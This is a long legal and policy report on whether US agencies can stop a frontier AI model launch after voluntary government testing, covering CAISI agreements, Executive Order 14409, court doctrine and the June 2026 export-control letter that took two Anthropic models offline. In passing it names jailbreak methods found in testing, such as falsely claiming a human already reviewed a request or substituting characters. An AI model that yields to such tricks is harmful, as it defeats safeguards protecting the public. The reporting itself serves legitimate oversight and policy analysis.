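# Whether the US Government Can Halt an AI Model Release After a Voluntary Review

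## How frontier models are reviewed and what an agency needs before it can stop one

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In the United States, the companies that build these models let federal scientists test them before release. No federal statute requires companies to submit models for testing, so the practice is called voluntary review.

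Federal officials have nevertheless intervened in launches. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and within ninety minutes the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were offline worldwide. The timing comes from *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a counsel at Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the government's AI oversight. Anthropic's compliance does not settle whether the order was lawful, because companies sometimes obey orders that a court would have struck down.

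### Two ways of launching a model

A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy.

Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and run the models on their own servers or a cloud partner's. Customers use the models through a website, an app or a programming interface, and every answer is computed on a machine that the developer or its partner controls. The developer can therefore end access at any moment, for everyone or only for some customers. It can also release a model in stages. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news article from May 2026, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It shared the model with only 50 organisations, which were using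 it to find and patch holes in their own software.

Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with many of its models. Users can then run the model offline, share it, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. An agency could order an American developer to delete its download page and could press American websites to remove their copies, but copies already on private computers, in the US and abroad, would still work.

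Stopping a model with downloadable weights is useful only before the weights are published, whereas a hosted model can still be shut down at any time after launch. A shutdown does nothing about code already written with the model or software flaws already found with it.

### What the testing agreements provide

The office that runs the tests is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which develops standards and does not regulate companies. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it was still CAISI when it signed its most recent agreements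 and during the disputes of June 2026.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out CAISI's tasks. CAISI was to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The tasks do not include enforcement. Lutnick also complained in the statement that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for regulation.

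OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 29, 2024) describes a memorandum of understanding with each company that would give the government access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements", and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) used the word "voluntary".

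Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST listed the purposes as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear government understanding of what the models can do. In Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the agreement looks much like a research plan, with shared datasets and workflows for testing how systems fail.

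Neither NIST nor Microsoft described any power to approve, delay or block a launch. The administration did not disclose the detailed terms of the new agreements when it announced them, so a company could conceivably have promised in private to wait for test results. But such a promise would depend on the company's consent. It would not give CAISI authority over a developer that refused to sign, or one that signed and later withdrew.

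The agreements can lead developers to fix weaknesses in their models' safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that, in earlier work with Anthropic, the evaluators found that a user could bypass the model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched these weaknesses. The article also suggests that companies take part voluntarily because they can help define what counts as safe AI and appear cooperative.

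CAISI's standing within the government is also weak. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the May 2026 agreements from its website within a week and gave no reason. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) found that CAISI had played only a peripheral part in the decisions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that no one in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to listen to it. By November the office had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting to the White House may give CAISI's findings more weight in a decision, but it gives the government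 no more legal power to act on them.

### Where a power to stop a launch has to come from

A federal agency can bind a private company only under a statute or the Constitution. An executive order, which is a written instruction from the President to executive branch officials, cannot give an agency power that neither provides. It can tell an agency to offer tests, as Executive Order 14409 did in June 2026 when it set up a wider voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes that order as stopping short of formal licensing.

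The leading case is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman, who feared a shortage of weapons, ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. The government's lawyers relied on the President's constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief, not on any statute. The steel companies sued and won by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither.

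Later courts have leaned more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential action into three categories:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Presidential power is then at its height, and a challenger will usually lose.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The President can draw only on the office's own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends heavily on circumstances.
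3. The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the President prevails only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government may seize private property, and Truman had followed none of them.

An order halting an AI launch belongs in the first category if an existing statute, fairly read, covers the launch, so much of the argument is about the wording of laws that Congress wrote for other goods. Without such a statute, lawyers could argue that the order falls into either the second or the third category. The government would say that Congress has left the question open. A company would answer that Congress knows how to create approval systems, since it has done so for new drugs, aircraft designs and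 nuclear reactors, and that it has not created one for AI models.

The government's best response to Youngstown is to invoke foreign affairs. In Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the Supreme Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute directly authorized it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. A hosted model that people in other countries can use has a foreign connection that a steel mill in Ohio lacks. This reasoning seems to support a limit on access from abroad much more strongly than a ban on serving Americans.

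Shortly before the June order, the policy scholars Ball and Frazier (2026) examined in *Kicking the Tires* whether the President could force developers to submit models for vetting. They considered the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, and concluded that none was a secure basis. They argued that voluntary testing could go ahead under agencies' existing powers. The statutes they considered did not include export control law, which the Commerce Department invoked against Anthropic less than six weeks later.

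### Four forms of a government stop

Officials can hold back a model in several ways, and these differ in how much law they need.

- A prohibition forbids an act outright. In June 2024, for example, the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky Lab from selling its antivirus software in the United States.
- A licence requirement forbids an act until an agency gives permission. Export controls work like this, and the Commerce Department turned to them for its June 2026 order against Anthropic.
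- A request asks a company to hold back and leaves the decision with the company. In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well.
- A refusal to buy withholds the government's own custom. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company declined to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, as SecureWorld reported.

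An agency needs a statute to impose a prohibition or a licence requirement, because these bind the company and carry penalties for disobedience. An official can make a request without one, because the company may refuse. In practice, a developer will consider what else the government could do to it, so a request from an administration that has just taken a competitor's models offline carries more weight than it would have a year earlier. When the government declines to buy, it acts as a customer under procurement law. That can cost a developer a great deal of money, but the developer can still sell to everyone else.

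### How courts check an agency's decision

A company that wants to challenge a stop will normally look first to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them.

To make a binding rule for a whole industry, an agency must usually publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. This procedure, called notice and comment, commonly takes many months, which is too slow for a model due to launch next week. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets agencies skip it for good cause, such as an emergency, and for military and foreign affairs functions. A decision addressed to a single company generally does not require notice and comment.

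Courts will not hear most APA suits until there is a final agency action. Under the test in Bennett v. Spear (1997), the agency must have finished deliberating, and its decision must have legal consequences. A CAISI test report does not qualify because it changes nobody's rights. A phone call from an official asking a developer to wait probably would not qualify either. A letter telling a company that it now needs a licence is much more likely to qualify. As a result, informal pressure is the hardest kind to challenge in court, even though it has the least legal basis.

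If a suit goes forward, the court asks whether the agency exceeded its statutory authority and whether its decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under the second test, judges can uphold a decision they would not have made themselves, but the agency must have examined the relevant evidence and given reasons that connect it to the decision. The Supreme Court explained this requirement in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm, a 1983 case about car safety. It faulted the government for scrapping a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags without considering a rule for airbags alone. An agency that halted one AI model might likewise have to explain why it left an equally capable competitor on the market, although judges tend to defer when the reasons concern national security.

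A completed voluntary review could matter in court because a favourable evaluation would be evidence, and an agency that ignored it would have a harder time defending its reasons. The review is not a licence, however, and NIST has never said that it protects a company from later action. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

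The APA has gaps that matter for AI. It does not apply to the President, as the Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), so a challenger has to challenge the actions of the agency that carries out an executive order rather than the order itself. Congress can also exempt an entire programme, as it did in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind today's export controls. Decisions under that act are exempt from the APA's notice-and-comment procedure and its provisions for review in court.

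## Executive Order 14409 and what completing its voluntary review settles

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long, and much of it concerns the defence of government computer networks. The voluntary review is in section 3, which gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and a framework for developers willing to submit their models.

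The order moved the lead role in the review from CAISI to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic spying and code-breaking agency), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (part of the Department of Homeland Security). NIST, CAISI's parent, was only one of the offices they had to consult.

Four weeks earlier, Ball and Frazier had proposed a review that was also voluntary but used publicly disclosed evaluations instead of the secret test in Trump's order. They had found no secure legal basis for compulsory vetting, so they wanted developers to give CAISI each significant new model for testing two or three weeks before general launch. If the results pointed to an imminent and serious incident, the director of the cybersecurity agency could draw on a federal recovery fund to help local governments and private companies secure their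 systems.

### How a model moves through the review

Under section 3(a), the Director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and other officials. The only criterion is cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

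The order gives no threshold, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July, because the threshold is part of the classified benchmarking process. A developer therefore can't check whether its own model meets it. The newsletter hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer can find out only by approaching the government. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so disclosure is at the officials' discretion.

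Section 3(b) describes what a participating developer can do:

1. It can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It can choose, together with the government, the trusted partners that will get the model early.

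Under the order, the government's access to a model can begin up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often described the 30 days as a review period before public launch, but the order sets no date for the public launch. If a developer wants its partners, say a bank and an electric utility, to start using a model on September 1, the government's access would begin on August 2 at the earliest. It could also begin on August 29, since the order sets no minimum.

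Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that this wording sets no end date for the partners' early access, so a developer and the government could agree to limit a model to those partners indefinitely. It also reports that officials first planned on a 90-day period and that the cut to 30 days did much to calm the industry. The 90-day period was in a draft that Trump dropped in May. A Hoover Institution paper describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of that draft.

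The order does not define "trusted partner" either. Just Security's essay treats this as part of a wider pattern of governing by controlling access to goods, money and information. On this view, the leading developers gain a government-backed advantage over smaller rivals, and the White House gains a say in who uses the best models. The order's text gives this some support, since officials were to design the framework "with AI developers" and the text mentions no other group. But the arrangement works only while developers agree to it, as the essay acknowledges, and a developer that wants to sell widely loses revenue every week it limits a model to a few partners.

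The Congressional Research Service worried more that the review would do too little. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive model details on federal systems would attract hackers.

### Why the review ends without an approval

When the access period ends, no official has to approve the model, reject it or determine that it is safe. The developer may launch the model, but the order would also have allowed it to do so without the review.

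Congress has created voluntary reviews with more final outcomes. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States screens foreign purchases of American businesses, and the parties to most deals can choose whether to notify it. Once the committee has cleared a deal, the government generally cannot reopen it unless the companies gave false information or broke their conditions. This protection, which lawyers call a safe harbour, exists because Congress provided for it by statute. Even a compulsory review may not provide a safe harbour. Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976, companies must report large mergers and wait before completing them, but the government may still sue later. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission sued over Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which it had reviewed and allowed in 2012.

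Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, where a developer would probably look first for a safe harbour, does not stop an agency from using licensing power it has under another law. It provides that nothing "in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This means only that section 3 is not itself a source of licensing power. To rule out licensing altogether, Trump could have told agencies not to require approval of any model under any statute.

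Section 5(a)(i) removes most of the remaining doubt by stating that nothing in the order is to "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law grants to an agency. Most executive orders include this provision. Because of it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had the same powers on June 3 as on June 1. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). That is a fair description of the politics, but there is no legal conflict, because BIS relied on export control law and not on section 3.

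Section 3(c) could still help a developer if the Treasury Department ordered it to delay a launch and cited only Executive Order 14409, because the developer could answer that the executive order disclaims any such power. Just Security's essay predicted that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no plausible statute behind it. Youngstown supports that prediction but has less force against an agency that can point to a statute, even one that Congress passed for another purpose.

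Under section 5(c), the order creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 50 days or left the developer off a list of trusted partners. Courts generally respect such clauses. The developer would keep any rights it has under other laws, so it might have a claim if an official leaked its trade secrets. Trump or a later president can amend or revoke the order at any time.

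### Whether a developer can say that it relied on the review

Suppose a developer submits a model, answers every question and hears no objection. It then signs up customers and spends heavily on computing power for the launch. A week later an agency orders the model offline. The developer's best reply is that the government examined the model and let the launch go ahead, so it should not be able to change its mind.

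This reply rests on the legal doctrine of equitable estoppel, which stops one side from going back on a statement that the other side reasonably relied on to its loss. It is an ordinary argument between private parties, but it almost always fails against the federal government.

In Heckler v. Community Health Services (1984), the Supreme Court let the government recover Medicare payments from a nonprofit that had relied on a government contractor's wrong advice. The nonprofit, which provided home health care in Pennsylvania, had asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims whether it could bill for certain staff costs that a federal grant already covered. The insurer's manager told it several times that it could. The Court reasoned that the nonprofit had lost only money it was never entitled to, and that it should not have relied on spoken advice from a contractor with no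 power to make policy. The Court added that anyone who deals with the government is expected to know the law. It left open whether the government could ever be bound by its agents' statements, a doctrine called estoppel, because citizens also have an interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government.

Six years later, in Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), the Court went further on claims for money. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn driving a school bus while keeping his disability pension. He received an out-of-date answer and lost six months of benefits. The Court held that he could not recover them because the Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury that Congress has not authorised. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the Court had reversed every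 finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

The holding in Richmond would not directly apply to a developer trying to keep a model online, because the developer is not asking for money from the Treasury. The developer could also prove a real loss more easily than the nonprofit in Heckler. But it would have difficulty showing that the government told it anything it could rely on. A test result describes what a model did in certain tests, and silence at the end of 30 days is not a promise. Relying on either would look unreasonable because section 5(a)(i) preserves every other federal power. Many lower courts also require "affirmative misconduct" by officials, which means something worse than bad advice or a change of policy.

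Estoppel has occasionally succeeded. In Watkins v. United States Army (1989), a federal appeals court stopped the Army from refusing to re-enlist Perry Watkins because he was gay. The Army had known he was gay from the start and had re-enlisted him several times over 14 years. A comparable AI case would need officials who repeatedly assured a developer in writing that they would not act, while knowing everything they later cited as their reason for acting. New information would weaken the claim considerably. If users found a way around a model's safeguards after launch, the agency could fairly say it had learned something the review missed.

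A signed contract would improve the developer's position, though probably not enough to keep the model available. The government could in principle go beyond the non-binding memoranda of 2024 and promise by contract not to restrict a model that had finished the review. A court would then ask whether the official who signed had the power to make that promise, and a NIST manager could hardly give away powers that Congress assigned to the Pentagon. In Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill (1947), the Supreme Court held that the private party bears the risk of being wrong about an official's authority.

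The contract would also have to be very clear, because courts are reluctant to conclude that the government has given up its power to regulate. The usual remedy for breaking such a contract is money. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy lenders to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. In United States v. Winstar Corp. (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promise, but the lenders did not get their accounting treatment back. A developer with an equally firm contract might win compensation while its model stayed offline.

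Reliance may be more useful for challenging an agency's reasoning. In Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the decision to end a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because officials had not considered how people had come to depend on it. A developer could similarly argue that an agency ignored the review and the investment that followed. If the argument succeeded, the agency would only have to reconsider its decision and explain it better. The argument also depends on review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and Congress exempted export control decisions from that review.

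### The August framework and what is known of it

The officials responsible for the framework met their deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had invited developers to a briefing the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. That seems inconsistent with section 3(b), under which officials were to design the framework with developers.

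Some people who attended the briefing told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that they thought officials had offered little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was natural for a document that would change with the technology. Mitchell's sources also said the White House would not publish the framework, and that officials had cited national security and the fact that it was unfinished.

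The fullest description of the contents is second-hand. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the nonprofit's lawsuit, summarises what people briefed on White House meetings told the news site Axios:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. The framework apparently does not define either part of this test clearly.
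- The review lasts 30 days and involves officials from several parts of the administration.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review. The developer's own employees have restricted access, and someone logs each use.

If the Axios account is accurate, the framework departs from the order in at least two ways. The order covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the framework's term, "national security", could include biological weapons or military planning. The framework also exempts models with downloadable weights, while the order does not distinguish them from hosted models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and officials told the industry that they might reconsider it. For now, the review excludes downloadable models, which an agency can usefully stop only before launch.

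No full text appears to have been published or leaked since. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers in the review may share a model with foreign governments. CAISI, the government's main civilian tester, had also stopped publishing its research by November, so outsiders cannot see its recent results.

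### The lawsuit for the records

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. On August 7, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury Department. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration set up under another part of the order.

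The nonprofit sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the agencies of failing to speed up the requests and failing to produce the records. It does not ask the court to strike down the framework. In its motion for an injunction, the nonprofit argued that new models were constantly passing through the review, so records disclosed many months later would come too late to inform decisions about them. It cited earlier cases in which courts had ordered agencies to hurry, including one over the legal justifications for warrantless wiretapping.

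Within two weeks the government had given Protect Democracy 132 pages. Marcus (2026), who received a copy from the group, judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had come to light only "very partly". The government and Protect Democracy then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report to the court on September 15. The administration still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

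The refusal came in a letter of October 30, with an index describing each record. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and withheld every page:

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
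| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even without the documents, the index shows that the messages identify partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, and that the government drew those names from customer lists submitted in confidence to the National Cyber Director. So officials were clearing individual customers more than a month before the framework was finished. The only record the government cited for the programme's legal authority was the draft order from May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The draft may name a statute. If it does not, the programme probably rests on the developers' consent alone.

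The government's case for keeping the framework secret looks uneven. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified information, but in August an unnamed White House official suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, adding that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government may have classified the document later, or the official may have spoken carelessly. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or allows secrecy, and the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. A framework written by officials does not seem to fit that description well.

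Exemption 5 covers internal advice and other privileged material. In NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co. (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot use it to conceal its "working law", the final positions it actually applies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly told Mitchell that final agency decisions of this kind are "textbook public records". The government also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a judge of the same district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the White House had circulated it widely within the government. Disclosure of the AI framework has gone further, since officials briefed private companies on it.

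Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6. Judges usually decide such disputes based on written statements from the agencies, sometimes after reading the documents in private. They give considerable weight to an agency's predictions of harm to national security, so the framework is more likely to be released if the court finds that officials never classified it properly.

### Whether agencies may apply rules they have not published

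FOIA also requires agencies to publish their general rules and statements of general policy in the Federal Register, even if no one requests them. An agency cannot hold a person to a rule it failed to publish, or let the rule adversely affect them, unless they had actual and timely notice of its terms.

The Supreme Court enforced the principle in Morton v. Ruiz (1974). Ramon Ruiz, a member of the Papago tribe in Arizona, lived 15 miles from his reservation and applied for federal assistance during a strike at the mine where he worked. The Bureau of Indian Affairs turned him down because its internal manual limited the aid to people living on reservations. The bureau had never published that limit, and the Court held that the bureau could not use it to deny his claim.

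Under this rule, a company whose staff attended the August briefing may have had actual notice of the AI framework, or at least of whatever officials explained there. A start-up that nobody invited had no such notice, so an agency could not lawfully penalise it for ignoring the framework's procedures. The rule does not apply to matters that fall under a FOIA exemption, so if a court accepts that the framework is properly classified, the government has no duty to publish it. A company punished under a secret rule could still argue that it had been denied due process.

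The protection is narrower than it sounds, because the framework is voluntary and an agency has little reason to enforce it directly. An agency that wants to stop a model will cite a statute and give reasons based on that model's risks. The framework may have shaped the decision, but a developer would struggle to prove that without seeing the framework's text. A customer left off a trusted partner list might have a better argument, since the selection process put it at a disadvantage. But the customer would first have to learn that the list existed and why it was left off, and the government has withheld all 28 messages that might contain that information.

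## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Both models were offline for all users by the night of June 12.

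### What "reviewed" meant before the launch

The US government tested Fable 5 before it went on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weak points. The testers were the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. The statement gives only a combined total, so the government's share is unknown. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

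The claim that the government had approved the launch came from unnamed people close to Anthropic, not from the company's statement, and it became stronger over a few days. One of them told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the June 9 date and that the government "did not object". By June 15, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) was reporting that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to the Reuters report that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

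No written approval appears to have become public, and no procedure existed for granting a formal one. Executive Order 14409 allowed 60 days to set up the review, and that period had barely begun. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that Anthropic could not have submitted the model to a process that did not exist yet. Officials still held the company to the order. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. Officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the order. It is unclear which provision they had in mind, since a developer may decline everything the order offers. They may have meant that Anthropic should act quickly when the government raised a concern.

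Later writers sometimes went further than the evidence. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, described Fable 5 as "reviewed and cleared by the government before launch". The government did take part in a review, but the claim that it cleared the model rests on anonymous sources on one side of the dispute. If they are right, an official told Anthropic to go ahead, but no statute gave that approval legal effect.

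Some early coverage suggested that officials had asked Anthropic to hold the launch and that it had gone ahead anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quoted Axios as reporting that the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models". Axios later updated its story to place these efforts on the morning of Friday, June 12, when the models had been out for three days and officials wanted the company to withdraw them. The revised version fits the other accounts better. Several days into the dispute, Zvi had not seen any White House official criticise the original decision to release the models.

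The administration faced some pressure for export controls before June 9, though apparently none of it was aimed at Fable's launch date. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the NSA was already urging the administration to impose emergency controls. The dispute at that time was about the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, which the administration approved, and later informed officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened export controls at that point. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off the telecommunications company without any such threat.

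### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past some of the model's safeguards, which Amazon reported to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Herrera and Nolan report that he did so the same day. Jassy added that he worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those made by Anthropic's competitors. It is unclear why Amazon was running the tests, though Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

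At 1 pm on Friday, according to an Anthropic source, an official phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Calls continued through the afternoon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, then told Amodei to expect a letter imposing export controls. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

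The 90 minutes were therefore the deadline given in the first phone call. Some later accounts, including the declaration by Protect Democracy's lawyer Deana El-Mallawany, describe the 90 minutes as the time between the order and the shutdown. According to Axios' timeline, Anthropic let the phone deadline pass and took the models down more than four hours after it received the letter.

### How an is-informed letter works

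Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an is-informed letter. The export control agency, BIS, uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China.

The procedure is short:

1. BIS decides that a company's exports carry a risk named in the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick cited section 744.22(b), which concerns the risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.
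2. A senior official notifies the company, or has someone else do it. The official can do this by phone if a signed letter follows within two working days. The notice has to identify the exports that need a licence and the kind of risk involved. The regulation does not require BIS to show its evidence or hear the company first.
3. The licence requirement applies as soon as the company has been told. BIS does not have to publish anything or invite comments.
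4. The company can stop exporting, apply for a licence, or try to persuade BIS to withdraw the letter. If it carries on without a licence, it risks fines and prosecution.

A letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor with an equally capable product can keep selling, whereas a rule applies to every exporter and BIS publishes it in the Federal Register. Licence decisions come later, once a company has applied to make a particular export, and the State, Defense and Energy departments normally take part in them. BIS can therefore use a letter to stop the exports at once and leave arguments about individual customers until then.

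Lutnick's letter was much broader than usual. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes him as requiring an "individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", until further notice. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on section 744.22(b) and on the Export Control Reform Act's power over emerging technologies, a power that an expert told Reuters the department had never used before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on a provision about specific countries. Lawyers also dispute whether either power covers a model that customers only reach over the internet.

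Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he acted because of the risk from foreign military intelligence. Both had seen the letter, and both descriptions seem fair. Lutnick named the category of risk the regulation requires but did not describe the jailbreak or anything else that led him to find that risk in these two models.

Anthropic seems to have negotiated for the letter's withdrawal instead of applying for licences. Individual licences would have been of little use because the company had, by its own account, deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

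### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

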